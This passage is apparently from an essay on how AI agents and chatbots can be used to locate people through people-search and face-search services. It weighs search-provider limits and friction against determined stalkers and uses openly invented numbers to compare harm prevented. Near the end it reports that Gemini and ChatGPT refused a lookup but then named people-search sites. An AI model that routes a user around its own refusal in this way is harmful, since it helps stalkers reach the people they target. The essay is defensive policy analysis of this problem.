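An open-weight model still needs a way to read the web. A company that sells search results to developers could leave people-search sites out of them, or show those sites only to customers it has checked. This is technically easy. *AgentDoxx*, for example, hid an entire forum from its agents' search results.

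Such a limit would apply even to agents that no AI company controls. It would be less useful against someone who only wants an address, because that person, or an agent operating an ordinary browser, could open a people-search site directly. People-search sites could block agents too, but they have little reason to because they earn money from lookups.

Face search engines are better placed to impose limits because there are so few. FaceCheck.ID could require its API customers to identify their own users. Otherwise, a blocked user may find the same face search inside an app with a different name.

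### Does friction help anyway?

Many people who would misuse an easy tool won't look for a harder one, which is the best reply to the criticism that these substitutes make access controls pointless. A man who is angry at midnight may type his ex-girlfriend's name into a chatbot already open on his phone. If it refuses, he may not pay for a report from an unfamiliar site, and he may no longer want one by morning.

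There is some indirect evidence for this. Before DROP, Californians had to contact each broker separately, and few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that 145 brokers had received no deletion requests and another 130 had received fewer than 100. After DROP let people reach every broker with one request, hundreds of thousands signed up. The comparison is imperfect, because DROP also brought publicity and a handful of brokers had already been getting millions of requests, but it still suggests that a modest amount of effort deters many people.

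Those people wanted to protect their privacy, however, and most were probably in no hurry. A stalker may be far more persistent.

The Flock cases are more relevant. Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief, searched for one license plate 411 times. He probably wouldn't have ordered 411 reports from a private investigator. Easy access seems to have made the abuse much more frequent, even if it didn't create the wish to follow someone. There is no study of what people do after an AI system refuses to find someone for them.

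Even if friction works as hoped, it may stop the less dangerous people. Suppose casual users make 500 of the 800 blocked attempts and determined users make the other 300, and that a determined user's success does ten times as much harm as a casual user's.

| | Casual | Determined |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 500 | 300 |
| Succeed elsewhere | 100 (20%) | 270 (90%) |
| Prevented | 400 | 30 |
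| Harm per success | 1 | 10 |
| Harm prevented | 400 of 500 | 300 of 3,000 |

The provider prevents 430 of the 800 blocked attempts, or 54%, but only 20% of the harm. The numbers are invented, and the two groups overlap, since someone who looks up an address on impulse can also turn up there with a weapon. Still, counting prevented searches could make a control look much more effective than it is.

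Providers can at least stop their chatbots from naming people-search sites after refusing a request, which undermines the refusal. Gemini and ChatGPT both named such sites for Sherman. The names aren't secret, and a survivor may need them to get her own details removed. But a chatbot could ask whose address the user is worried about. It could then give someone in California who wants their own address removed a link to DROP, which doesn't help users find other people's addresses.
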